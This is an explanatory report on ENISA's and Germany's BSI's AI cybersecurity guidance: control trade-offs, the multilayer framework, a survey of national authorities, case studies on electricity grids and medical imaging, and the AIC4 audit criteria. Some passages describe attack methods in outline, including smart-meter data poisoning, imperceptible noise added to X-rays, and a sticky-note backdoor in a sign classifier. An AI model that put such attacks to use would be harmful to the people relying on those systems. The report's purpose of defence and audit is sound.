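ENISA's version of the chain also contains two slips. Its main table of vulnerabilities lists the model design vulnerability twice and omits the one about the team's awareness, which appears only in the annex. The annex lists the lack of a process for maintaining security as a *control* for widely known models, though ENISA presumably meant that the organisation should have such a process.

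ENISA advises matching controls to the threat and the setting. It doesn't rank them or say how many would be enough, so a team that can only afford a few would need other guidance to choose among them.

### What the controls cost

ENISA's clearest warning is that differential privacy can greatly reduce a model's performance. Differential privacy is a mathematical standard under which a model should come out nearly the same whether or not any one person's record was in the training data. Developers usually meet it by adding random noise, which hides individuals but also blurs the patterns the model is supposed to learn. ENISA tells teams to first estimate how much protection they need.

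Explainability can conflict with security too. ENISA wants models that people can understand, even if developers have to simplify them, and notes that the law may require explainability. But decisions that are easier to understand can be easier to manipulate. In a NIST presentation, Vassilev likewise lists explainability and resistance to attack as properties that an organisation cannot maximise at the same time.

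Some caveats appear only in footnotes. Modifying inputs should not reduce performance on honest ones too much. STRIP, which looks for backdoors by disturbing inputs and measuring how much the predictions vary, may be too slow for large datasets. Other controls also have limits. Enlarging the training data dilutes poisoned data meant to make a model generally worse, but it does less against a backdoor, and the extra data may itself be unreliable. Keeping a model's details secret makes attacks harder, but some users and developers want open models.

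The list gives no such warning for adversarial training, probably its best-known defence. It should, because NIST reports that adversarial training usually makes a model less accurate on ordinary inputs and that generating the examples takes a lot of computation. For the station, the lower accuracy could mean more false alarms when nobody is attacking it.

ENISA acknowledges in the report's conclusion that controls often trade performance for security. It doesn't quantify these losses or the benefits, so a team can't weigh one against the other. ENISA's *Artificial Intelligence*, the press notice for the report, promises to explain how to deploy controls without hampering performance, but the report's advice is mostly to study the specific case.

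ENISA wrote, "There is no silver bullet for mitigating ML-specific attacks." An attacker who knows about a control may adapt and get around it, although the control can still make the attack harder. ENISA also acknowledged that researchers had not validated the machine learning controls in depth and had no standard way to compare them. It called for common benchmarks and wanted them enforced so that organisations would use the methods that perform best.

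The assessment still held in March 2025, when NIST described an inherent trade-off between robustness and accuracy and reported that stronger attacks had defeated many proposed defences. The defeated defences included several types ENISA had listed, such as defensive distillation, tools for detecting adversarial examples, and gradient masking, which tries to hide the gradient from the attacker.

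## What does ENISA's multilayer framework ask for?

ENISA's first two reports on AI dealt mainly with machine learning. They gave less attention to the servers and networks a model runs on, the companies that supply its parts, and its retirement from use. Polemi and Praça wrote the multilayer framework of June 2023 to fill these gaps. It was also a stopgap until the AI Act's technical standards were ready. ENISA also sent national authorities a questionnaire, because the Commission wanted to know what they required of AI systems and how they enforced those requirements.

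The framework's main recommendation is to treat AI security as an addition to ordinary IT security. Because an AI system is software running on computers, the organisation first protects those computers in the usual way (Layer I), then addresses the weaknesses specific to AI (Layer II), and finally meets its industry's requirements (Layer III).

There is some evidence for this order. Polemi and Praça cite *"Why do so?"* (2022), in which Grosse and colleagues surveyed 139 people who work with machine learning in industry. Most of the attacks they reported had hit ordinary infrastructure, while 2.1% (about three people) reported evasion and 1.4% (about two) reported poisoning. The figures probably understate attacks on models, since a company may never notice a poisoned dataset, unlike an attack that locks its servers.

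### Layer I: the infrastructure

Polemi and Praça divide an organisation's IT into six building blocks, a scheme from Polemi's 2017 book on the cybersecurity of ports:

1. physical infrastructure, such as buildings and machines
2. networks and telecommunications equipment
3. IT applications and technologies, including AI
4. digital services
5. data and the processes that handle it
6. users and procedures

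The organisation has to protect confidentiality, integrity and availability in all six blocks. AI is in the third block, but a model's training data belongs in the fifth and the people who label that data belong in the sixth, so a team that looked only at the third would miss much of the system.

Under the framework, an organisation first analyses the risks to all its assets, including who might attack and whether they have the means, a motive and an opportunity. This produces a list of threats to every asset, with a risk level for each. The organisation then chooses controls, and Polemi and Praça refer it to ISO 27002 and similar catalogues for these.

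Layer I also covers certification and law. A company can have a server that hosts an AI model evaluated under the Common Criteria, an international standard for judging the security of IT products. In 2023 no equivalent method existed for the AI itself, and Polemi and Praça warn that a fixed list of requirements would quickly go out of date because the system changes.

The most useful law on the list is NIS 2, the EU directive on the security of essential services, which requires the organisations it covers to assess and reduce their risks. The list also includes the European Chips Act and the EU's common defence policy, but a company's security team could probably do little about either.

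In discussing this layer, Polemi and Praça write that "No new standards or legislative instruments are needed", only guidelines, good practice and tools. This is puzzling, since the framework exists partly because standards were late, and its annex lists several that were still in development. Four months later, Polemi's (2023) conference slides, *The proposed Framework for AI good Cybersecurity Practices (FAICP)*, listed a European standard on AI risk management as under preparation.

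### Layer II: the AI system

The organisation now repeats the risk analysis for the AI system itself. It first breaks the system into its parts: data sources, data, algorithms, models, processes and users. For each part, it asks which desirable properties the system could lose.

Polemi and Praça define eleven of these properties, some of which are easy to confuse. A *reliable* model gives consistent results and keeps to a minimum standard. A *robust* one meets an agreed minimum under any circumstances, and a *resilient* one limits the damage from an attack and recovers. The others include accuracy, fairness, privacy and explainability.

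Anything that could damage one of these properties counts as a threat, so the list is much longer than in ordinary security. It includes poisoning and evasion, but also bias and unexplainable decisions, which Polemi and Praça call social threats. They base this on the view, taken from NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, that the harm an AI system does depends on the people and institutions around it as well as on its code. They want security specialists to work with social scientists, psychologists and lawyers.

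There is a reasonable case for including bias, because someone may poison a dataset to make a model unfair, and the same checks on the data can catch both deliberate and accidental distortions. But Polemi and Praça say that rating these threats requires a widely accepted scale based on shared social and ethical values, which did not exist. Without that scale, a security team could rate bias as "high" but be unable to say what "high" means.

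CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282*, a draft European standard of May 2026 on the cybersecurity of high-risk AI systems, has a narrower scope. It focuses on attempts by unauthorised outsiders to alter a system's use, outputs or performance, and leaves human oversight, data governance and the protection of fundamental rights to other requirements. This makes the security team's job more manageable, provided that others in the organisation meet those requirements.

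Layer II also calls for *continuous risk assessment*. Polemi and Praça argue that AI systems keep learning after deployment, so a weakness may appear long after the first analysis. This is too sweeping, because many models stay fixed until their developers retrain them. Even fixed models still need attention, though, because the data they receive and attackers' methods can change.

The framework suggests combining the assessment with anomaly detection, which means watching automatically for unusual behaviour, but it doesn't say how often to repeat the assessment or how large a change should trigger a new one. It asks organisations to do this assessment even though it describes the traditional methods as inadequate and calls for new ones. Polemi still listed dynamic risk measurement among the open challenges in October 2023.

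For technical threats, the framework relies on ENISA's earlier work. It repeats the eight general threat categories from 2020 and five of the six machine learning threats from 2021, with a much shorter list of controls. It omits the oracle attack, in which someone learns about a model by querying it. Polemi and Praça don't explain the omission. They may have included it under "model or data disclosure", but the controls they give for disclosure are access control and federated learning (training a model on data that stays with its various owners). Neither does much to stop a paying customer from learning about the model through a large number of permitted queries.

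They also warn about "no-code" tools that let employees build a model in minutes without specialist skills. If every department builds its own models, nobody can check them all. They recommend rules on who may use such tools, and software that can audit how the models were trained.

The framework doesn't specify a document that Layer II should produce. The natural choice is the risk list from Layer I, extended with threats to the AI system, a control for each threat, and a rule for when to review the list.

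The framework's stated scope also runs from concept to decommissioning, but the framework reprints the 2020 lifecycle, which has no retirement stage, and gives no advice on retiring a system.

### Layer III: the sector

In Layer III, the organisation considers where and for what purpose it uses the system. It would begin by collecting the security guidance for its industry and comparing it with the risk list to produce a set of extra threats and controls.

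Polemi and Praça cover four sectors, the ones for which they found relevant guidelines, and the entries differ a good deal:

- *Energy* warns of outdated control systems, remote maintenance and suppliers with a weak security culture.
- *Health* describes three ways into a connected medical device: the device itself, its communications and its software.
- *Automotive* summarises five attack scenarios from ENISA's study with the Joint Research Centre, including altered street signs, poisoned data for recognising stop signs and jammed sensors.
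- *Telecommunications* mostly lists what AI is good for, such as chatbots and fraud detection, and refers to a Dutch report on supervising the risks.

Only the automotive entry describes attacks on AI in any detail. Almost all of the health entry would also apply to an insulin pump without AI.

The framework's introduction says this layer lists the high-risk systems in the AI Act, but no list appears. It also describes high-risk systems as those that process personal data. This can't be right, since the questionnaire later refers to high-risk AI in machinery and toys, which doesn't have to process personal data.

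### An invented bank

A hypothetical bank can illustrate how the layers stack. It decides who gets a loan using a model it trained on ten years of repayment records.

In Layer I, the bank lists its servers, networks, databases and staff. It then analyzes the risks and finds that several former contractors can still log in to the repayment database. The bank disables their logins and records the problem, its risk level and the remedy.

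In Layer II, the bank asks what a person with access to the records could do to the model. A dishonest loan broker might pay someone to mark his clients' unpaid loans as repaid, so that the model learns to rate anyone he sends as low-risk. The bank starts checking changes to old records and comparing approval rates between brokers. It also finds that the model rejects applicants from one district unusually often. The framework treats this as a threat too, even though no attacker is involved, and the bank has to find out whether the difference is justified.

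Layer III has no entry for the bank's sector, although Polemi and Praça searched for good practice in finance. The bank would have to find the rules itself, probably starting with DORA, the EU's law on digital resilience in the financial sector, which Beltrán Pardo and colleagues mention.

The order matters because if the bank had begun with Layer II, a former contractor could have changed the training data again after the bank cleaned it. But closing the accounts isn't enough, because the broker may still supply false information through the ordinary application form.

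### The survey of national authorities

ENISA sent its questionnaire to national competent authorities, the bodies that supervise cybersecurity or AI in each member state, and received ten responses. The 30 questions covered five policy areas: skills and education, research and testing, cooperation, infrastructure, and regulation.

| Question | What the respondents reported |
|---|---|
| 1. Work with schools and universities | Most collaborate on cybersecurity, but most have no AI security topics ready |
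| 2. Awareness campaigns | No specific campaigns; two publish studies and one has issued guidance |
| 3. Guidance on AI security | Four mentioned related measures; two offer guidance covering the AI lifecycle |
| 4–5. Courses and practical training | No AI security modules; one mentioned self-study material |
| 7. Support for secure innovation | Two mentioned projects using AI for cybersecurity, one research on secure use, two calls concerning AI |
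| 8. Informing companies of requirements | Most do not yet; one mentioned workshops, one direct contact |
| 9. Checking that products meet them | One said that outside companies do this |
| 10. Help for small firms | Two offer voluntary guidance; one talks to firms directly |
| 11. Test environments | Three have them for IT in general, none for AI |
| 13. Information on laws and standards | Three share it |
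| 14–16. Incidents and threat intelligence | Three use ordinary cybersecurity channels |
| 17. Promoting new initiatives | One knows NIST's AI framework but uses its own rules |
| 18. Sharing information with companies and others | One has direct contacts; one has begun informally |
| 20. Monitoring systems over their lifecycle | One reported an AI ethics committee, one a duty to keep registers of AI systems |
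| 22. Sanctions | One mentioned a legislative framework |
| 24. Measures for assessing controls | One publishes criteria for cloud services, including AI |
| 25. Quality of datasets | One uses registers and impact assessments |
| 28. Duties on testing and oversight | One applies the criteria of the proposed AI Act |
| 6, 12, 19, 21, 23, 26, 27, 29, 30. Exercises, metrics, dynamic risk assessment, infrastructure audits, auditors, evaluation, regulated products | Nothing specific to AI |

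Polemi and Praça conclude that readiness was low. The authorities knew that AI brought new risks, but mostly expected to handle them through existing procedures and were waiting for the AI Act to set any further requirements. No respondent required dynamic risk assessment, which is essential under the framework.

The survey is good evidence that some measures existed. For example, at least two countries had guidance on AI security, and at least one made organisations keep a register. But it is poor evidence about the EU as a whole, because the write-up treats each response as one member state, which leaves out 17 of the 27, and doesn't give the number of authorities that received the questionnaire. If three of the 27 countries had required dynamic risk assessment, a random sample of ten countries would have missed all three about 23% of the time.

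The ten respondents were also not a random sample. The criteria for cloud services sound like the BSI's AIC4, and one respondent described a label for responsible businesses much like Denmark's D-seal, so Germany and Denmark probably both answered. If more active countries were more likely to reply, the true situation was worse than the survey suggests. But a blank answer may only mean that a different authority in the same country handled the matter. The AI Act was also still a proposal, so the authorities had no obligations under it yet.

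A smaller flaw is that the write-up gives the number of mandatory questions as 14, but marks eight as mandatory in the text and 19 in the charts. Readers therefore can't tell which blank answers came from people who were free to skip the question.

Polemi and Praça recommended repeating the survey periodically. ENISA's cybersecurity index for 2026 measures general national maturity, so it can't replace a repeat survey, but it does cover incident response. According to InfoCom's *ENISA* (2026), member states averaged 71.53 out of 100 overall and only 54.76 for their incident response teams, with large differences between countries. If authorities send AI incidents through the ordinary channels, as three respondents said, the quality of the response will depend on those teams.

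### Signposts instead of tests

The main complaint about the framework is that it refers readers to other documents more often than it gives instructions. Much of Layer III is a reading list. On testing, Layer II summarises a draft by ETSI and names a few tools, such as Microsoft's Counterfit, which automates attacks on models. The framework doesn't set any test that a system could fail, so the invented bank could work through all three layers and still not know whether its loan model was secure enough to use.

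People who have used or reviewed the framework partly support the complaint. *Interplay of ISMS and AIMS in context of the EU AI Act*, a 2024 paper, combines the framework with IT-Grundschutz, Germany's modular catalogue of ordinary security measures. Its method is to list an organisation's AI assets, check which ones the existing modules cover and develop new modules for the rest. This puts the framework's main recommendation into practice, and it seems a sensible way to avoid writing a second security manual. However, the paper relies on additional AI security standards to find the actual controls.

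In 2025, Beltrán Pardo and colleagues were still asking ENISA for a practical guide to securing AI systems, minimum standards for different types of system, and measurable criteria with benchmarks. They also wanted templates and checklists for the national bodies that would handle notifications under the AI Act. The framework had probably not provided all of this already.

Polemi and Praça did not present the framework as a test specification. They wanted it to be useful in any sector, and a threshold that made sense for a loan model would be useless for a car that has to recognise stop signs. They also wanted it to be "expandable", so that others could add new practices to each layer, and Polemi described its benefit as helping people find existing standards and good practice.

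Good tests were also hard to write. The tester of a payroll program knows what each employee should receive, but nobody knows for certain whether a rejected loan applicant would have repaid. The ETSI draft uses the term "test oracle problem" for this lack of a known right answer to compare with the output.

This defence is convincing for 2023 but weakens as standards arrive. CEN-CENELEC's draft has a chapter on verification and testing, with separate sections on poisoning, adversarial attacks, confidentiality and acceptance criteria. The draft is still out for comment, with publication listed for January 2027, so nobody can yet say how well its tests work. But it shows that a general document can also specify what to test. Like the framework, it leaves the security of the underlying IT to other standards. ETSI's EN 304 223 also combines established practice with measures for AI, according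 to Digital Watch.

The framework is expandable, but that helps only if someone adds to it. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) considers its basic controls essential for any AI deployment, but finds no guidance on prompt injection or on attacks that exploit the trust between AI agents, and notes that the framework came out before modern agents were common. The timing excuses the gap on agents more than the gap on language models, because the BSI had published a paper on language models the month before. Polemi and Praça list multi-agent systems as a type of AI but don't identify any threats specific to them. A company that deploys an email assistant today can use Layer I largely as it is, but will need newer guidance for most of Layer II.

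## What did ENISA find in its two sector case studies?

The multilayer framework's entries on energy and health contain little about attacks on AI. ENISA published a longer case study on each sector alongside the framework because, as the European Commission explains, every sector has its own security requirements and threats. Both studies have the main title *Cybersecurity and Privacy in AI* (2023). The study on electricity grids covers models that forecast supply and demand, and the one on medical imaging covers a model that helps radiologists find osteoporosis, a disease that weakens bones.

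In each study, ENISA invents a realistic system, lists the threats to it, and identifies the vulnerabilities and the controls that address them, much as it did in 2021. It now also covers privacy, which it treats as equally important as security. It counts breaches of principles in the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, as threats. Most of these privacy threats come from the organisation itself rather than from an attacker, for example when it collects more data about its customers than it needs.

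### The electricity grid

An imaginary national electricity supplier wants to use as much wind and solar power as possible. Each day it estimates how much renewable electricity it will produce the next day and how much its customers will use. Conventional power plants have to cover the difference.

The supplier uses two models. A recurrent neural network, which suits sequential data, predicts renewable production from weather data and the characteristics of the panels and turbines. SARIMAX, a statistical method that accounts for seasons and outside influences, predicts consumption from smart meter readings, population statistics and a calendar of holidays and events.

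The meters send their readings along the power lines to a concentrator, a collection point at a local substation. There, data engineers remove names, addresses, and phone and meter numbers, then add the households' readings together. Only the total goes to the supplier's central data store and then to the model. Staff see both forecasts on a dashboard and decide whether to switch on more plants.

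The actors are the supplier's staff, its customers and the outside providers of weather, population and calendar data. The assets include the data, both models, the meters, the concentrator, the servers and the programming libraries.

By default, the supplier collects one reading per household per day. It needs the customer's consent for hourly or half-hourly readings, which can show when somebody is at home. ENISA says that after a leak, a burglar could choose a time when the home is empty, a marriage could break up, or an employee could lose their job.

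### From a hacked meter to a wrong forecast

In ENISA's main poisoning example, an attacker uses a worm (a program that spreads by itself) to take over smart meters and create abnormal readings. The readings pass through the concentrator and join the historical data. The supplier retrains its models every week, so the false readings could reach the model within days. The model then overestimates the next day's demand, and staff who trust it may switch on power plants that aren't needed. ENISA rates the resulting disruption as High.

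ENISA acknowledges that a shortage would be worse. An attacker could presumably cause one by making the meters report too little. But the model's output is only advisory, and staff also have other figures, such as a minimum amount of electricity to produce.

Several of ENISA's controls could interrupt this attack. The supplier can keep the meters' software up to date and compare each reading with the household's past consumption, its contract and other households. It can train the model on many years of data, so a few false readings have less effect. It can also use "bagging", which combines several models trained on different data. If four models predict 50 units of demand and a poisoned fifth predicts 60, the average is only 52.

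Other controls that ENISA lists against poisoning would do little here. Encryption protects readings on their way to the supplier, but these readings are already false when they leave the meter. ENISA also recommends STRIP, which tests a model by disturbing its inputs, and suggests replacing a week of summer weather with winter weather to see whether the forecast changes. That test checks the production model, but the worm has corrupted the data for the consumption model.

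The supplier's routine tests might miss the attack too, because they use the most recent 15% of the data. If the attack is still under way, the test data contain the same kind of false readings, and the poisoned model may look accurate. An independent figure, such as the amount of electricity delivered, would be a better check.

### From an altered X-ray to a wrong diagnosis

The other study describes an imaginary medical practice that wants to analyse X-rays faster. A scanner sends each X-ray to a computer, where the radiologist enters the patient's name, age, sex and body mass index. The computer sends everything except the name to a model in the cloud, which returns the probability that the patient has osteoporosis. The radiologist considers the image and the probability, then makes the diagnosis.

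Because training such a model from scratch would cost too much, the practice downloads an image classifier from a large technology company and retrains its last layers on former patients' X-rays, which its radiologists have labelled. This makes the practice dependent on the technology company and the cloud provider, whereas the electricity supplier runs its models on its own servers. The practice's assets include the scanner, the diagnostic computer, the model and three databases: one for training, one for later retraining, and one that stores complete patient files in case of a lawsuit.

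To carry out an evasion attack, an attacker first has to compromise the scanner or its software. The attacker then adds noise to the image that is too faint for a person to see. Suppose the model gives a woman with osteoporosis a score of 8% instead of 80%. If the radiologist relies on the score, the woman goes home without treatment. The opposite error could lead to a healthy patient being treated.

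The radiologist is the main safeguard, and a careful one could still read the X-ray correctly because the noise doesn't visibly change it. But ENISA warns of automation bias, in which radiologists trust the model too much and gradually lose their own skill. It also counts this excessive trust as a privacy threat, "unfair processing", because patients expect an expert to make the diagnosis. This threat exists even when nobody is attacking the system.

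ENISA's specific controls against evasion are adversarial training and a more resilient model, for which it again suggests defensive distillation. It says neither control affects performance, but NIST's later findings on adversarial training make this doubtful. Protecting the scanner seems more promising, because this attack depends on compromising the scanner or its software. ENISA recommends up-to-date software and authentication between the scanner and the computer, but lists these measures under other threats.

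A more serious gap is that ENISA assigns no control for the downloaded model, although it lists unsafe models as a vulnerability and promises to describe the risks of reusing them. Oddly, ENISA does assign a control, the use of reliable sources, in the grid study, where the electricity supplier doesn't download a model.

### What the sectors have in common

All ten threats in the grid study reappear in the imaging study, which adds three.

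| Threat | Electricity grid | Medical imaging |
|---|---|---|
| Compromised components | An attacker takes over a meter, the concentrator or a workstation | An attacker cracks a password and enters the data store |
| Poisoning | Hacked meters send false readings | A malicious radiologist mislabels X-rays |
| Human error | An engineer forwards household data without anonymising them | An administrator exposes a database |
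| Data disclosure | An attacker reads data in the concentrator | Spyware on the diagnostic computer collects patient data |
| Unlawful processing | The supplier takes hourly readings without consent | The practice cannot justify using the data |
| Unfair processing | The supplier changes bills using the forecasts | The system diagnoses men better than women |
| Lack of transparency | The contract omits how the supplier uses the data | Patients don't learn that the practice keeps their files for lawsuits |
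| Diversion of purpose | The supplier sells the data | The practice sells the data to insurers |
| Collecting too much | Meters record consumption in real time | The practice gathers data on other diseases |
| Keeping data too long | Household data stay in the concentrator for months | Records stay beyond the legal period |
| Evasion | Not listed | A compromised scanner adds noise |
| Inaccurate data | Not listed | Wrong data make the model unreliable |
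| Unsuitable model | Not listed | Unrepresentative data produce a biased model |

Evasion is absent from the grid study partly because of how ENISA labels attacks. An attacker who falsified incoming weather data could fool a working model, but ENISA classifies this as a compromised component rather than as evasion.

The controls overlap to a similar extent. The grid study has 23 and the imaging study 29, and 20 appear in both, including access limits, staff training, logs and the deletion of old data. A shared control can serve a different purpose in each study. For example, a "more resilient model design" defends against poisoning in the grid study and against evasion in the imaging study.

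Only the supplier has to obtain consent for detailed readings, anonymise household data and check that its data sources are reliable. The practice has nine controls of its own, including reliable labelling, checks for bias, review by an ethics committee and supervision of the cloud provider. Most of these differences come from the setting, since radiologists label X-rays by hand while meters record consumption automatically.

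Pascu (2025), in *ENISA AI and Cybersecurity*, lists such differences between uses, including their risks and operating environments, among the challenges of certifying AI.

Some of the overlap is probably copied text. In the imaging study, ENISA tells the practice to check its "energy consumption anticipation data processing", and the grid study's summary mentions attacks on a "home assistant". More seriously, ENISA advises the practice to tell patients that their data are "not directly used by the model". The same sentence appears in the grid study, where it is defensible because the model receives only totals, but it is false for the imaging model, which analyses each patient's X-ray, age, sex and body mass index.

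### How bad, and how likely?

ENISA rates the severity of each impact as Low, Moderate, High or Critical. It based the cybersecurity scale on ANSSI's and the privacy scale on one from CNIL, the French data protection authority.

| Impact | Electricity grid | Medical imaging |
|---|---|---|
| Damage to reputation | High | High |
| Phishing or targeted advertising | Moderate | High |
| Feeling of invaded privacy | Moderate | Moderate |
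| Disrupted electricity production | High | n/a |
| Robbery, divorce or job loss | High | n/a |
| Changed electricity bills | High | n/a |
| Loss of control over personal data | Moderate | n/a |
| Physical and permanent injury | n/a | High |
| Lawsuit | n/a | High |
| Lost opportunities, such as a loan or job | n/a | High |
| Feeling that fundamental rights were infringed | n/a | Moderate |

These ratings are little help in setting priorities, because a lawsuit ranks as high as a permanent injury. On the privacy scale, High means that people should be able to overcome the consequences and Critical covers irreparable harm, so a permanent injury seems to fit Critical better. The grid study also leaves human error out of its severity table, although ENISA says such errors could expose household data.

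ENISA separately rates how much each system needs availability, integrity and confidentiality. Both systems have a low need for availability, because staff can work without the model for a few days, and a critical need for integrity and confidentiality. For privacy, the need for integrity is low in the grid study, because billing is outside the scenario and so an altered total does not change anyone's bill. It is critical in the imaging study, because an altered X-ray can harm the patient.

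ENISA did not rate how likely the threats are in either study. It chose the algorithms from published research, made assumptions about the organisations, and told readers to reassess those assumptions for their own systems. It did not attack a working system or count incidents. The studies show how to apply ENISA's method, but they are not evidence that anyone has poisoned a demand forecast or altered an X-ray to fool a model.

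ENISA (2023) offers that other kind of evidence in its first threat landscape for the health sector. The agency analysed 215 publicly reported incidents from more than two years and found that ransomware, which locks up data until the victim pays, accounted for 54% of the threats. A hospital with a limited budget could use that figure to set priorities, but the imaging study has no comparable figure.

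### When privacy and security conflict

The most useful part of the studies is probably ENISA's account of each control's side effects. The clearest conflict is at the concentrator, where adding up the households' readings protects privacy but makes a single hacked meter harder to find. The supplier therefore has to look for abnormal readings before adding them up, while they are still personal data. ENISA accepts this, provided the supplier restricts access to the checking tools and audits them regularly.

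A similar conflict arises after a break-in, when investigators want detailed records that identify people but the supplier should already have anonymised or deleted them. Security controls such as logs and login systems can also create new personal data by recording what employees do, so ENISA wants the privacy assessment to cover the logs. Keeping details of the model secret can conflict with the GDPR's transparency requirement.

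The same control can affect privacy differently in the two sectors. Using more years of training data protects both models against poisoning. According to ENISA, this creates no privacy risk for the supplier because the stored data are anonymous totals. The medical practice, however, has to keep more patients' X-rays, which could then be stolen. ENISA also suggests that the practice could keep training data for two years, which limits how far it can follow the advice to collect "multiple years" of images.

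The imaging study is less clear about which data count as personal. It calls the former patients' data "anonymised" in some places and "pseudonymised" in others. The practice replaces names with random numbers but keeps a list matching the numbers to the names, so the data are only pseudonymised and the GDPR still applies.

ENISA compares the choice between security, privacy and performance to an equation with three variables. It gives no general rule for making that choice, but it does settle some individual cases. For example, it tells the supplier to train on many years of data, even if the forecasts become less accurate, because a disruption to electricity production would be serious.

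## How does Germany's BSI make AI systems auditable?

In an audit, an independent person checks a system, and the way an organisation runs it, against a list of criteria. ENISA's multilayer framework is of little use to an auditor because it sets no test that a system could fail. The BSI, by contrast, started from what auditors need. It explains that reliable criteria, methods and tools must exist before anyone can issue a security certificate, and in 2019 it set up a centre of expertise on AI to coordinate work on all three. The BSI has since published several catalogues of criteria, but methods and tools have been harder to obtain.

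### Why inspecting a neural network reveals so little

In *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications*, Berghoff, Neu and von Twickel (2020), who all worked at the BSI, explain why the usual software checks work badly on *connectionist* AI, such as neural networks, which learns from examples. In *symbolic* AI, people write the rules, so a programmer can read them and find the faulty one. A neural network has only its parameters, about 345 million of them in the early language model BERT, and nobody can read those as rules.

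An auditor therefore has to detect an attack from the model's behaviour, which may look normal. In one of the paper's examples, an attacker adds pictures of stop signs with a yellow sticky note to the training data and labels them as 100 speed limit signs. This plants a backdoor, and the model passes the usual tests because it still reads ordinary signs correctly. A cruder poisoning attack that makes the model worse at everything would show up in the test results.

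A model can also pass a test for the wrong reason even when nobody has attacked it. In another example, photographs of yield signs carry the printed tag "@yieldphoto", and the model learns to recognise the tag instead of the sign. If the test photographs come from the same collection, they carry the tag too, so the model still gets an excellent score.

Methods from explainable AI can expose this kind of mistake. One draws a heat map of the pixels that contributed most to an answer, and here it would highlight the tag. But Berghoff and colleagues considered these methods immature, and an attacker can manipulate them by altering an input so that the answer stays the same while the explanation changes completely. A sensible-looking heat map is therefore weak evidence that a model works properly.

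Because an auditor can learn so little from the finished model, the three authors want developers to keep evidence of how they made it. The record can include the data, the settings, the intermediate results and a short reason for each step. Developers would protect these files with digital signatures, which show who signed a file and whether anybody has changed it since. An auditor with a sample of the original data could then check the intermediate results. These checks can show that nobody tampered with the data after the signing, but the signatures would still be valid if the sticky notes were already in the pictures when the developer bought them.

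### AIC4, an audit catalogue for AI in the cloud

The BSI published its *AI Cloud Service Compliance Criteria Catalogue (AIC4)* in February 2021. Cloud services were a sensible place to start because customers usually cannot examine the models they rent. The criteria cover seven areas: security and robustness, performance and functionality, reliability, data quality, data management, explainability, and bias.

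Some of these areas are narrower than they sound. The BSI's web page on AIC4, *Criteria Catalogue for AI Cloud Services*, explains that the agency has no mandate to judge ethical questions, so the catalogue covers bias only where it affects information security. ENISA's multilayer framework counts unfair loan decisions as a threat, but an AIC4 auditor might have no reason to mention them. An AIC4 audit also doesn't establish whether the provider processes personal data lawfully.

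The explainability criterion requires the provider to analyse whether its customers need explanations and, if they do, to take suitable measures. Because the provider's own decisions largely determine what this involves, the BSI wants the audit report to set out the need, the measures and their limits so that customers can judge for themselves.

AIC4 contains only the criteria specific to AI. Everything else comes from C5, the BSI's general catalogue for cloud security, and a customer usually needs a report on each. According to the consultancy Rödl (2025), independent auditors carry out C5 audits under ISAE 3000, an international auditing standard. The BSI's *C5 introduction* describes two types of audit. In both, the auditor checks whether the provider meets the criteria at the time of the audit. In the second, the auditor also checks whether the provider met them over a past period. The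 second type is more informative because a provider can fix problems just before an audit. AIC4 allows similar audits.

An AIC4 report describes the provider's procedures and measures and what the auditor did to check them. It is not a certificate, and there is no procedure for certifying that a provider meets AIC4. The BSI doesn't choose the auditors or read their reports. It warns customers that having a report doesn't mean the service is robust or accurate enough for their purpose, and that they bear any remaining risk. It recommends that customers ask for new reports regularly, for example every year.

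This arrangement gives customers information they could not get on their own, but only those who can interpret it will benefit. A hospital with two IT staff, for example, may well never read the report.

AIC4 remains voluntary, but German law now makes C5 binding in health care, as Rödl explains. There is little public evidence of how many providers have gone through an AIC4 audit. Cognigy, which sells customer service automation software, advertises that it has, and offers a guide to the audit in *Explainable AI*. KPMG, an auditing firm, presents AIC4 as a way for providers to demonstrate security under the AI Act. An AIC4 report could supply useful evidence for that, but the BSI wrote the criteria before the Act was proposed.

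The BSI has not revised AIC4 and says it does not plan to, because international work on criteria and test methods is still changing quickly. Elsewhere on the same page, it promises that a revision will address federated learning and reinforcement learning, but this looks like an older answer that nobody removed. The lack of criteria for reinforcement learning matters more now than in 2021, because developers routinely use it to train language models. C5 does have a new edition, which according to KPMG draws on the planned EU certification scheme for cloud services and on NIS 2. An auditor who combines the old AIC4 with the new C5 should check that the cross-references still match.

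### From requirement to evidence: manipulated inputs

Suppose an insurer rents a cloud service that estimates repair costs from photographs of damaged cars. A dishonest customer could alter a photograph very slightly so that the model sees a crushed door where there is only a scratch. (The insurer, the service and the figures below are invented, but the criteria are real.)

The requirement that the provider manage its risks systematically comes from criterion OIS-06 of C5. The provider could show the auditor a register of risks, with an owner and a review date for each.

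AIC4 criterion SR-02 then requires the provider to include attacks specific to AI in that process, so the altered photograph needs an entry. Berghoff and colleagues suggest assessing such an attack by considering the attacker's goal, the attacker's knowledge of the system, the available defences and the resources the attack requires. For example, a fraudster who can send in a photograph of somebody else's wrecked car has no reason to calculate pixel changes. The provider should probably deal with that trick first, though fraudsters may then turn to altering pixels.

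The provider must also analyse what could happen if the model is not robust, and adopt safeguards. It might train the model on altered photographs and advise insurers to have a person review every estimate above €2,000. The evidence would include the analysis, the training records and the advice to customers.

Berghoff and colleagues recommend testing a defence on the assumption that the attacker knows which one the provider uses, just as cryptographers assume that an enemy knows the cipher but not the key. To estimate the worst case, testers should assume that the attacker knows everything about the model. They also need to check that they carried out their own attacks correctly, because researchers have often made mistakes here, and a badly executed attack fails and makes the defence look strong.

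Suppose the provider attacks 1,000 photographs this way and 40 of them fool the model. The BSI asks for a report showing the customer what kind of robustness the service has, how far the provider has ensured it, and what the limits are. A useful entry would therefore include the 4% failure rate, the method of attack, the largest change the testers allowed, and the attacks they left out, such as stickers on the car itself.

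The insurer then has to decide whether 4% is acceptable. It might be if a person reviews the expensive claims, but probably isn't if the insurer pays claims automatically.

The auditor can confirm that the provider analysed the risk, ran the tests and reported the results. Judging whether the tests were good enough is much harder, and the BSI says it is an open question how far anyone can audit robustness.

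### The certification readiness matrix

The BSI held workshops with Fraunhofer HHI, a research institute, and the TÜV-Verband, the association of Germany's technical inspection companies, to find out which parts of an AI system auditors can already check. The partners published white papers in 2021 and 2022, both with the main title *Towards Auditable AI Systems*. According to the BSI, the second workshop produced a new method, the certification readiness matrix, which the partners applied to the use cases speakers had presented.

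One axis of the matrix covers the system's lifecycle and its embedding, meaning the larger system and organisation around the model. The other lists technical aspects such as security. Each cell covers one aspect at one stage, such as the security of the model during training. In slides for an ENISA conference, the BSI (2023) adds the conditions of each particular use as a third dimension. For example, a system that recognises traffic signs would need different checks on a fenced test track than on a motorway.

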